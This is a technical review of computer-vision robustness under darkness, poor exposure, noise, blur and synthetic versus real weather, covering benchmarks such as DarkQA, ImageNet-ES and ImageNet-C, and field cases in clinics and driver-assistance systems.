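A long exposure clips highlights. If a street lamp and a white sign both exceed the brightest level the sensor can record, the file stores 255 for both, and no later correction can separate them. At night, lamps light the scene from different directions than the sun does, so shadows fall in different places and create new edges. Many lamps also tint the scene. The camera can amplify the weak blue signal under a yellowish lamp, but this also amplifies the noise in the blue channel.

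Even the darkening itself requires some care, because stored pixel values are not proportional to light. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, a test of VLMs in dark rooms that was first called DarkEQA, convert each value x (scaled to between 0 and 1) to approximate light, reduce it, and convert it back:

x′ = ( 2^(−ΔEV) · x^2.2 )^(1/2.2)

ΔEV is the number of times the light is halved. At ΔEV = 7.5, the light falls to 1/181 of its original level, but the stored pixel value falls only to about 9%, so a grey pixel goes from 120 to 11.

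This helps to explain why models in *VLM-RobustBench* lost only 1.6 points on average when pictures were cut to a tenth of their brightness. If the program multiplied the stored values, as image software usually does, the change corresponds to about 160 times less light. A real camera would produce a very noisy picture in such light, but the darkened file has no added noise and keeps every edge, though with about 26 brightness levels instead of 256.

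### Questions about dark rooms

Park and colleagues add the missing noise by simulation. Their program

1. undoes the camera's processing to estimate the raw sensor values;
2. divides the signal by a number between 100 and 300, draws a random count of light particles for each pixel, and multiplies the result back up;
3. adds noise from the electronics, faint horizontal bands and rounding errors;
4. darkens the picture to one of five levels, from ΔEV = 2 to ΔEV = 9, and processes it into an ordinary image file.

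The researchers checked the method on normal photos of rooms for which they also had real low-light photos. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated and real noise (0 means identical distributions) was 3.3, compared with 14.8 when the photos were only darkened. The simulation still has a weakness. Noise in a real camera gets worse as the light fades, but the paper gives the same noise range, 100 to 300, for all five darkness levels, even though it describes the noise as depending on the level.

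The test uses views of 52 scanned homes and has about 9,400 multiple-choice questions, such as what kind of room is shown, what colour an object is, or which object is closest. Six open-weight VLMs from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families lost accuracy as the pictures got darker, and lost more when noise was added than with darkening alone. Accuracies of 30% to 35% at the two darkest levels were no better than guessing (33%). At the darkest level, some models did worse than GPT-4 did when given only the text of the question.

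At that level, LLaVA-OneVision reported objects that weren't there in only 5% of cases, but it missed 89% of the objects that were. It answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions, although black was right for only 15%, and "living room" to 67% of the room questions, although this was right for 32%. A household robot using such a model would report that a room was empty instead of reporting that it couldn't read the picture.

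Brightening the pictures with image-enhancement software before passing them to the VLM helped at the two darkest levels but hurt at the three milder ones. A robot that always enhanced its pictures would therefore do worse in ordinary dim light.

Very dark files can be easier for a program than for a person. In a second experiment, Park and colleagues darkened the frames of recorded walks through homes and asked open-ended questions about them, with a language model grading the answers. GPT-4o scored 75.0% on the original frames, 72.4% at ΔEV = 4 and 66.8% at ΔEV = 7.5. People scored 85.1%, 74.2% and 50.7%. A likely reason is that a screen shows pixel values of 9 and 11 as almost the same black, whereas a program reads the exact numbers. Someone who could turn up the brightness might do much better. (Plausible guesses about what homes contain may also account for part of GPT-4o's score.)

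### Photographing photographs

Simulations can leave something out, so Baek and colleagues used a real camera. In a small dark room, they showed 2,000 ImageNet photos from 200 classes on a television and photographed each one many times with a Canon, switching two ceiling lamps on or off and varying the shutter time, aperture and ISO. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. For the test set, they photographed 1,000 of the originals with 27 manual settings and five auto-exposure shots under each lighting condition.

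The manual settings combine three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second), three apertures and three ISO values. Together, these differences make the brightest setting about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, so many of the photos are almost black or almost white. Because a sensible photographer would not choose most of these settings, a model's average over all 27 is a poor guide to its performance in ordinary use.

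A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it affects most objects. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed the same 1,000 test photos on A4 sheets of matte plastic and photographed those. They used six lighting settings, varying the brightness of two lamps and the side the light came from. They left out complete darkness because the photos would have been black. This second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

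The table gives the accuracy of six classifiers. "Best setting" is the manual setting that worked best for the model on the screen photos. "Lens" is a method that chooses the camera settings for each scene.

| Model | Original photos | Screen, auto-exposure | Screen, best setting | Screen, Lens | Prints, auto-exposure | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 80.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
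| ResNet-50 with augmentation | 87.0% | 53.2% | 84.0% | 83.1% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2% | 51.8% | 83.8% | 81.2% | 21.8% | 45.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 89.0% | 85.3% | 30.8% | 55.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |

With auto-exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 points on the screen photos and 68 on the prints. With the best exposure setting, it lost only about 6 points on the screen photos, so photographing a screen explains little of the loss and exposure explains nearly all the rest. The setup may exaggerate this effect. Auto-exposure programs generally set a medium brightness across the frame, and here the frame contained a glowing picture in an otherwise dark room. They might work better in an ordinary living room.

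ResNet-50 recognises fewer images when they are printed than when they are shown on a screen. Even if a print counts as recognised when the model classifies any one of its 27 manual photos correctly, the score is only 63.1%. The same standard gives 92.4% on the screen, which is higher than the score on the original photos because only one of the 27 photos has to be classified correctly. Either printing and room light removed detail that ResNet-50 needs, or the 27 settings are too far apart to include a good exposure for many of the prints.

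Lighting made less difference than the camera settings. With auto-exposure, ResNet-50 was right on 34.4% of the screen photos with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy was 87.6% on the original photos and ranged from 34.9% to 39.4% on the prints across the six lighting settings. So auto-exposure evened out most of the differences in lighting, but accuracy stayed low. With fixed camera settings, turning the lamps on or off changed a model's accuracy by as much as 18 points.

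### Letting the model choose the exposure

Lens, the method in the table, treats the camera as adjustable. The camera photographs a scene with several settings p, the model classifies each photo x(p), and Lens keeps the answer from the photo with the highest confidence:

chosen setting = the p with the largest value of max P( class | x(p) )

where P is the probability that the model gives to each class. Lens requires no training and no labels. Over 12 models, it raised average accuracy from 59.8% with auto-exposure to 85.6% on the screen photos, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the prints. By comparison, when Baek and colleagues replaced half of ResNet-50's additional training photos with screen photos from ImageNet-ES, its average over the manual settings rose only from 49.6% to 55.8%.

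A fixed camera setting can provide much of Lens's advantage over auto-exposure. In the table, the best single setting beats Lens on the screen photos for all six models. A compromise setting, the same for all models and for both screen and prints, averaged 58.3% on the prints, only 1.5 points below Lens, but 73.4% on the screen, 12 points below. Baek and colleagues found these fixed settings using the correct answers, which a camera in the field doesn't have, and the dark room hardly changed from one photo to the next. Lens is more useful where the light varies or where nobody can work out a good setting in advance.

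All 27 photos take 2.4 seconds, which is too slow for anything that moves. Six randomly chosen settings take about half a second. With those six, ResNet-18 lost less than half a point of accuracy on the screen compared with using all 27, but nearly 8 points on the prints. Choosing the six from the settings with the shortest shutter time is faster still, but ResNet-18 then scored 71.2% on the screen and 2.1% on the prints. At 1/1000 of a second, a glowing screen is bright enough to photograph, but a sheet of plastic under a lamp comes out nearly black. A developer who had tested only on the screen would have concluded that short exposures are safe.

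Lens can also pick a photo about which the model is confident and wrong. Im and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the five photos that affect the model's early layers most like ordinary ImageNet photos do, then taking a vote among slightly altered copies of them. With the same version of CLIP, this method scored 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on the prints, compared with 84.4% and 64.7% for Lens. They also varied the brightness and colour of the auto-exposure photos in software, but this brought little or no benefit, as one would expect if the camera never recorded the missing detail.

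Photos that suit a model often look bad to people. In three of the lighting settings, Lens chose pictures so dark or so bright that a person might struggle to see the details, and ResNet-50 with augmentation got 64% to 67% of them right. The same model got 20% to 49% right with auto-exposure or a setting that looked good to people. The researchers judged the pictures by looking at examples and didn't have volunteers name the objects, so it's unclear how much harder these pictures are for people. Still, a developer can't safely choose a camera's exposure by eye. If people also need to check the pictures, as in a hospital, the camera may have to take a separate picture for them.

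Both datasets consist of photos of flat screens or prints, a limitation that more photos would not remove. When Baek and colleagues moved the light from left to right, the shadows inside the printed photo stayed where they were, and a glass bottle in a photo got no new reflections. The datasets therefore test exposure, noise and uneven brightness, but not how shadows and highlights move across real objects. They also come from a single camera model, and nothing in the scene moves, so long exposures cause no motion blur.

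### Light on real objects

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, test VLMs on pictures of solid objects, mostly in scenes where a robot might work. They describe an image as a function of four things:

I = F( M, V, L, G )

M stands for material (such as glass or polished metal), V for viewpoint, L for lighting and G for geometry, which covers clutter, stacking and objects that hide one another. The benchmark has 7,183 examples. Annotators selected 2,927 from existing datasets and collected another 1,660 from the internet or their own cameras. The remaining 2,596 are ordinary pictures that an AI image editor altered, for example by adding a patch of glare. Annotators checked each edit, but the editor may also have changed small details that matter to the answer.

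The models answered the same questions before and after the pictures were edited, so the results are directly comparable. The table gives averages for each family of models.

| Model family | Before the edit | After the edit | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% | 24.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% | 15.5 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.7 |
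| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 0.1 |

The last column is a poor guide to robustness. It puts InternVL3.5 first and Qwen3.6 last, but InternVL3.5's accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall, and Qwen3.6 was still right four times as often after the edit. The low scores probably have little to do with visual ability. Many of the questions require the model to mark an object with a box, which counts only if its overlap with the correct box is at least 95% of the area the two cover together. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 almost never managed this.

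The drops combine all four kinds of edit, so they don't show how much of Qwen3.6's 24-point drop is due to lighting. But Wu and colleagues give separate scores for four kinds of bad light on the full benchmark. The table lists them for two commercial models and for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had the best overall score of the 16 models.

| Lighting | Examples | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
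|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture too dark | 521 | 41.8% | 44.3% | 55.3% |
| Part of it too dark | 319 | 53.4% | 46.6% | 59.2% |
| Whole picture too bright | 364 | 54.4% | 45.6% | 61.8% |
| Part of it too bright | 575 | 65.9% | 54.1% | 71.0% |
| All examples, including other problems | 7,183 | 46.2% | 44.8% | 58.1% |

All three models did worst when the whole picture was too dark and best when only part of it was too bright. But each row contains different questions, and the commercial models have no scores for the same scenes in good light, so part of the pattern may come from the questions rather than the lighting. Stacked objects were much harder than bad light for GPT-5.5, which was right on only 21.8% of those examples.

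GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 may have scored low overall partly because Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 64 tokens, or about 50 words. That is enough to name an option or give coordinates, but a model that normally reasons at length before it answers may run out of room. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the Qwen model sees better.

Wu and colleagues also tried repairing the images. A small Qwen model identified the problem with each image, an AI editor corrected it, for instance by brightening a dark room, and the Qwen model then answered using both the original and the edited version. Its accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0%, although some correct answers became wrong because the editor had changed something important.

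### Clinics and roads

Poor light caused trouble for a Google AI system in Thai clinics several years before these benchmarks. The system checked photos of the retina for damage from diabetes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, report on its use at 11 clinics. A good photo of the retina requires a dark room, where the pupil widens and lets in more light, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too poor to grade.

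Rejecting a bad picture is safer than guessing, but patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photo. An accuracy figure based only on gradable images would leave these patients out.

In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested automatic braking for pedestrians in four cars and found it ineffective at night. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, tested 23 vehicles at night in 2022, only four earned the top rating. Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at the institute, published a study of real crashes that year. She found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians hit them 27% less often overall, but no less often on unlit roads in the dark. Many of these cars combine a camera with radar, so the results describe whole braking systems and not just their vision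 models, and newer cars may do better.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises, relies on cameras alone. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how it copes with poor visibility. The investigation began in October 2024 and initially covered about 2.4 million cars and four crashes, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency.

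By July 2026, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, reports that sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the camera's view each time. NHTSA had moved to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. It gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 requests, including one for records related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". It was also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the warning for degraded performance, which turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

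NHTSA's inquiry into low-visibility crashes involving FSD appears to be still open. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) treated it as ongoing on 5 December 2026, but the article is machine-written and therefore weak evidence.

Calculating an error rate from nine crashes requires knowing how far these cars drove in glare, fog and dust. The crashes alone also do not show that radar would have prevented them. Finding out would require comparing cars with and without radar over similar distances in the same conditions, or testing both on a track with artificial fog and a low sun.

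## Do artificial tests predict results on real photographs?

The case for artificial tests is strongest for weather. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, points out that real fog comes with changes in light, traffic and scenery, that researchers can record its density but not choose it, and that they usually have no clear picture of the same scene. If a detector misses more pedestrians on a foggy morning, the cause may be the fog, the low sun or the heavier traffic. With artificial fog, every foggy picture has a clear version that is otherwise identical. The test is also cheap, and anyone can repeat it exactly.

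Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) argue in *Failure or Drift?* that an artificial test is useful only if it leads to the same engineering conclusion as the real condition. Suppose a port has to choose between two camera systems for foggy mornings. If one works better in artificial fog and the other in real fog, a port that relies on the artificial test will buy the wrong system, however precise the test was.

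Most studies check for agreement by running the same models on both kinds of picture. With xᵢ for model i's score on the artificial test and yᵢ for its score on real photographs, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when the scores are unrelated. An r of 1 doesn't mean that the scores are equal, since a test that put every model 20 points too low would also get 1. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) therefore adds the average difference between the two scores, and Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks and so shows whether the test puts the models in the right order.

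### ImageNetV2 and six other natural test sets

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including 38 artificial corruptions and seven natural test sets. One is ObjectNet, the photos of household objects at odd angles. Two consist of single video frames, and in two more, a frame counts as correct only if the model also classifies every neighbouring frame correctly. ImageNet-A contains photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ImageNetV2 is the closest of the seven to ordinary ImageNet.

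Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to test classifiers on new photos from the same source. They collected Flickr photos uploaded in about the same years as the originals, kept the same classes, and closely copied the original instructions to the online workers who checked the photos. From the photos that passed, they drew ten per class, or 10,000 in all. Accuracy was still 11 to 14 points lower than on the original validation set, although the models ranked in nearly the same order.

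Much of the drop comes from differences in how clearly the photos show the object. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a photo showed the intended object. When they instead took the ten photos per class with the highest agreement, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per photo, some unclear photos get high agreement by luck and are included in the new set. With 40 workers per photo, agreement was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained.

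The photos in ImageNetV2 are slightly less clear-cut than those in the original ImageNet test set, but they aren't noisy or foggy. This matters for Taori and colleagues' best-known result, which compares models' effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts) on artificial corruptions and on ImageNetV2. Among models with special robustness training or extra data, the correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05, and the other natural test sets led to similar conclusions. Brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors, but no single corruption was a consistently good predictor.

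Only training on larger and more varied data, such as a billion Instagram photos, helped on several natural sets. The gains were small. At best, a model lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the typical 8.6, and one network trained on 300 million photos had no effective robustness. In a separate experiment, cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the variety of images may matter more than their number.

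The study shows that a good average on artificial corruptions is weak evidence of general robustness. It doesn't test whether results on artificial fog, snow or darkness predict results in the real condition, because none of the seven sets isolates any of the three.

### Artificial blur and real blur

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested whether results on artificial blur predict results on real blurry photos. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photos from 100 classes. They then compared ten models on these photos and on ImageNet-C's four kinds of artificial blur. The table shows six of the models. AugMix and DeepAugment are data augmentation methods.

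| Model | Error on artificial blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| with adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| with speckle noise in training | 62% | 56.9% |
| with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| with both AugMix and DeepAugment | 45% | 51.7% |

Across all ten models, the Spearman correlation is 0.94, so artificial blur ranks them in almost the same order as real blur. But it exaggerates the benefit of training with data augmentation. AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced error by 20 points on artificial blur but only 7 on real blur. This fits the finding from ImageNet-C-bar that some of the improvement from such methods is specific to the test. The real photos have no sharp versions for comparison, so nobody can calculate how much the blur itself reduced accuracy.

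The benefit didn't extend to every kind of change. On Google Street View pictures of shop fronts, ResNet-50's error was 27.2% in North America and 56.7% in France. AugMix reduced the error in France only to 55.4%.

### Which corruptions to put in a suite

A suite may predict natural shifts better if its designers choose the corruptions more carefully. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured the overlap between each pair of 40 candidate corruptions. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one also helps it handle the other. A suite with many overlapping corruptions counts the same weakness several times.

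A clustering program sorted the 40 into six groups: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortions and a mixed group. The researchers then drew thousands of random suites. For each suite, they correlated each model's average drop in accuracy with its drop on a natural test set, across 21 models. The table gives averages over five natural sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two collections of drawings and other artwork.

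| Suite | Number of corruptions | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Three from each of two groups | 6 | 0.67 |
| Two from each of three groups | 6 | 0.69 |
| One from each of six groups | 6 | 0.72 |
| Three from each of six groups | 18 | 0.75 |

Covering more groups helped even when the number of corruptions stayed at six. Balance also helped. In suites of 12 corruptions, the average correlation fell from 0.74 to as low as 0.68 when a few groups dominated. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P scored between 0.65 and 0.70. Their weakest results were on artwork, but on ImageNetV2 they beat the new suites, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 compared with 0.79.

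Those last figures look incompatible with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and ImageNetV2. A likely reason is that Laugros and colleagues correlated plain drops in accuracy, whereas Taori and colleagues first subtracted what clean accuracy predicts. If better models tend to lose less on both tests, plain drops will correlate even when special training has no effect of its own. Laugros and colleagues describe their models' clean accuracies as comparable, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a very large network with extra pretraining. The plain correlation is enough for a team that only wants to pick a good model, but a researcher who wants to know whether a training method adds robustness needs to account for clean accuracy first.

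### Photographed snow, fog, night and rain

Artificial weather can change which driving model looks best. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranked 11 driving models under clean conditions and again with artificial corruptions. Noise and overexposure hardly changed the order, but artificial snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models. Only tests on pictures of real snow can show which of the two rankings is right for winter.

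Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial corruptions with real ones for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear street photos. The team applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to Cityscapes at severity 3 and compared the models' scores on those images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photos of similar streets in fog, rain, snow and at night.

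| Artificial corruption | Real condition | r |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather, though they add that individual corruptions can fail. The other rows are a good reason to keep photographing fog and night. The brightness filter makes pictures lighter, so it is not surprising that it predicted results at night poorly. But artificial frost, which overlays a picture of ice, predicted results in real fog about twice as well as artificial fog did. Evidently an artificial effect doesn't have to resemble the real one to correlate highly with it. Some of the correlation may arise because good models do well everywhere, although that would also apply to artificial fog, which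 had a low correlation.

How well artificial rain predicts results in real rain depends on the program that generates it. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) compared four rain generators with the real rain in ACDC. One that draws only streaks lowered segmentation scores far more than real rain did. Two others left the models close to their clear-weather scores. The fourth, the researchers' own CascadeRS, also adds fog, puddles and reflections (a blurred, upside-down copy of the scene on the road). For one of three models, scores under CascadeRS largely overlapped with those in real rain, but the other two scored lower than they did in real rain.

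In CascadeRS, reflections on the wet road reduced accuracy more than the rain streaks did, so a generator that draws only streaks leaves out a major part of the problem. Choosing a generator by how realistic its images look is also unreliable. In a survey of 77 people, a generator that barely affected the models ranked second for realism.

Artificial tests can also rank VLMs in the wrong order. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about degraded videos. Gemma 4-31B and InternVL3.5-38B both scored higher than Cosmos-Reason2-32B in all four artificial driving conditions but lower in all four real ones. In the Qwen3.5 family, however, accuracy rose from the smallest model to the 27-billion-parameter one on both the artificial videos (56.0% to 80.3%) and the 572 real ones (65.7% to 82.2%). An artificial test may therefore separate weak models from strong ones but be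 unreliable for choosing between two strong ones.

### Finding a camera's position

Thomas and colleagues studied a different task, working out a moving camera's path from its video. Robots and self-driving cars use this to locate themselves. The error is the typical distance between the estimated and the true positions, after the two paths have been lined up:

error = √( (1/N) Σ dᵢ² )

where dᵢ is the distance at moment i and N the number of moments. The researchers altered one recorded drive in 115 ways and compared two learned systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. They then ran both on real drives in other conditions. The table shows which system had the smaller error, and by how much.

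| Real drive | Artificial version | Better on the artificial version | Better on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain with changed contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Cloudy winter morning | Fog with changed contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
| Cloudy evening | Changed brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

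The researchers conclude that the systems ranked in the same order under artificial rain and fog as under the real conditions, but not under the simple lighting filter. The evidence for this is thin. DROID-SLAM did better in all three artificial versions, so always recommending it would have been right just as often. Each real condition is a single drive on a different route, and even in clear weather the better system changed from route to route. The "fog" comparison uses a drive on a winter morning that was not chosen for its fog.

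The altered drive, where the route stayed the same, gives a firmer result. DPVO did better in 30 of 43 comparisons using flat image filters, but DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 using effects that account for depth and scene structure. A team that tested only with the flat filters would probably have picked DPVO. Realism may not fully explain the difference, though, because the two groups also contain different effects. For example, only the filters include file compression.

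### Which artificial tests have earned trust

Artificial blur has the best record, but only for ranking models, not for estimating how much a training method will help. Artificial snow has one strong result, for segmentation of street scenes. Artificial rain is usable if it includes wet roads and testers have checked that it reduces performance about as much as real rain. Filters that add uniform fog are poor substitutes for real fog. Fog that thickens with distance is more physically realistic, but data from a single winter drive is not enough to show that it predicts real results. For night, brightness filters failed in both comparisons, and real photographs taken with the camera's own exposure settings, as in ImageNet-ES, are a safer test.

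### Checking the match on a small real sample

A tester with a few hundred real photographs can check a filter before relying on it, starting with its strength. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of models that count people in crowds, measures simple statistics of real rain and snow photos and requires each artificial severity level to fall between their 10th and 90th percentiles. The same comparison can also reveal a filter that changes images in the wrong direction. Real rainy pictures are softer than clear ones, but the first rain filter in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026), a study of street photos, changed the relevant statistic the opposite way. The researchers rebuilt it with overcast light, a wet road, haze and drops on the lens.

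The next step is to rank several models on both sets of pictures and compare the rankings. Two models are too few, because a worthless test would pick the right winner half the time. With four, it would get the whole order right by luck only one time in 24. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) ranked four models that look for road debris in drone pictures. The order was the same on real and synthetic pictures, and Gemini came first in all 10,000 random resamples of each. In subsets of matched size, the complete order held 71% of the time. However, all four models scored lower and raised more false alarms on the synthetic pictures, so the synthetic set could identify the best model but not predict its false-alarm rate on real pictures.

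The number of photographs needed depends on how close the models are. Suppose two models classify 300 real photographs, and only the first is right on 30 of them while only the second is right on 15. The first model leads by 5 percentage points, with a paired margin of error of ±4.3, so its lead is just distinguishable from chance. If the models disagreed equally often but the lead were only 2 points, the tester would need about 1,400 photographs. These photographs need labels, because methods that estimate accuracy without labels have been validated mainly on artificial sets such as ImageNet-C, according to *ODP-Bench* (2025).

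## Do more accurate and larger models close the gap?

The best models now classify the corrupted images in ImageNet-C almost as accurately as clean ones. ResNet-50 lost 37 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C, while the best model in a 2025 comparison lost about 4. Part of the improvement may come from training newer models on web photos that already include noise and blur. Models with almost the same clean accuracy can still differ widely on corrupted images, so testing under bad conditions still matters.

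### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on clean images. On many test sets the points lay almost exactly on a line. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.990 for artificial fog on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The models ranged from simple programs that look up the most similar training picture to large neural networks. Making a network bigger, training it for longer or giving it more pictures from the same source only moved it along the line.

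The plots use a stretched scale, much like the logit. Each accuracy a becomes

z = Φ⁻¹(a)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Miller and colleagues also prove that such a line appears in a very simplified version of the problem. Each picture is a long list of numbers, scattered around one of two class centres, and a classifier draws a flat boundary between the two classes. Here z is the distance from a class centre to the boundary, divided by the amount of scatter. If a shift multiplies the distance by α and the scatter by γ, then for every such classifier

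z(shifted) ≈ (α / γ) · z(clean)

The shift may also move the centres in a random direction. With enough numbers per picture, that direction is almost certainly nearly parallel to the boundary, so the move hardly changes the result.

Suppose the scatter doubles and the centres stay where they are, so that z halves.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.7% (z = 2) | 99.87% (z = 3) |
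| Accuracy under the shift | 84.1% (z = 1) | 93.3% (z = 1.5) |
| Drop | 13.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Increase in errors | 7 times | about 50 times |

B is better in both conditions, so the clean score picks the right model. B also loses fewer percentage points. But someone relying on B's clean score would expect one mistake in 740 pictures and get one in 15. If the line holds, clean accuracy ranks models correctly but overstates how well they will do. The gap here shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio of errors, so whether it closes as models improve depends on the measure.

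Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness comes with mastering a task, so researchers could put less effort into measuring it. They gave nine language models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with each question in 24 versions that differed in wording and settings. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently the models answered. Much of that figure is probably due to the datasets ranging from easy to very hard. On one dataset, two OpenAI models scored within a point of each other, but the larger answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller only 56%. The study tested only text, so it is weak evidence about how vision models handle fog or blur.

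### Web-trained models on ImageNet-C

*DINOv3* (2025) gives ImageNet-C scores for nine recent vision models, including Meta's DINOv3, which learns from images without labels or captions. The researchers left each model unchanged, trained a simple classifier on its embeddings of clean ImageNet photos, and tested the classifier on other image sets. The table shows six of the models and, for comparison, ResNet-50. The ImageNet-C accuracies are estimates calculated from the mCE and AlexNet's average error of 79%.

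| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | mCE | ImageNet-C accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 billion | 76.1% | 76.7 | 39% | |
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 88.4% | 19.6 | 85% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 2 billion | 89.3% | 22.7 | 82% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 1 billion | 87.3% | 24.1 | 81% | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 1 billion | 89.1% | 30.0 | 76% | 78.6% |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 85.9% | 31.2 | 75% | 69.7% |
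| EVA-CLIP | 18 billion | 87.9% | 33.0 | 74% | 71.9% |

All six models are far ahead of ResNet-50, but their clean accuracy is a poor predictor of how they compare with each other on corrupted photos. SigLIP 2 has a slightly higher clean score than DINOv3 but makes about 50% more errors on corrupted photos. Size is no better a predictor. EVA-CLIP is the largest model but has the worst mCE in the table after ResNet-50, while DINOv2 does much better with about a sixteenth of EVA-CLIP's parameters. Web-DINO is as large as DINOv3 and makes 1.6 times as many errors. Training data and methods evidently matter more than size.

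The models rank differently in the last column, which uses photos of household objects at odd angles. SigLIP 2 almost matches DINOv3 there, and DINOv2 comes last, so a good ImageNet-C score doesn't guarantee that a model will perform well on unusual viewpoints.

*SwordBench* (2026) reports that strong noise still lowers CLIP's accuracy, with a visible drop starting at severity 3 for Gaussian noise and severity 4 for shot noise. The researchers left out severity 5 because it often hides the object completely.

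### Where the line breaks

Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 gave one of the worst linear fits Miller and colleagues found, with an R² of only 0.44. In their simplified model, the linear relationship depends on the shift increasing the scatter by the same factor in every direction, which may explain the poor fit. Neighbouring pixels in ordinary photos tend to be similar, but Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so it adds proportionally much more variation in fine detail than in broad areas of light and dark. A classifier that relies on fine detail presumably loses more accuracy, and its clean score doesn't show this. When the researchers added noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose to 0.93. All the corruptions fit a line better on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10, for reasons that remain unclear.

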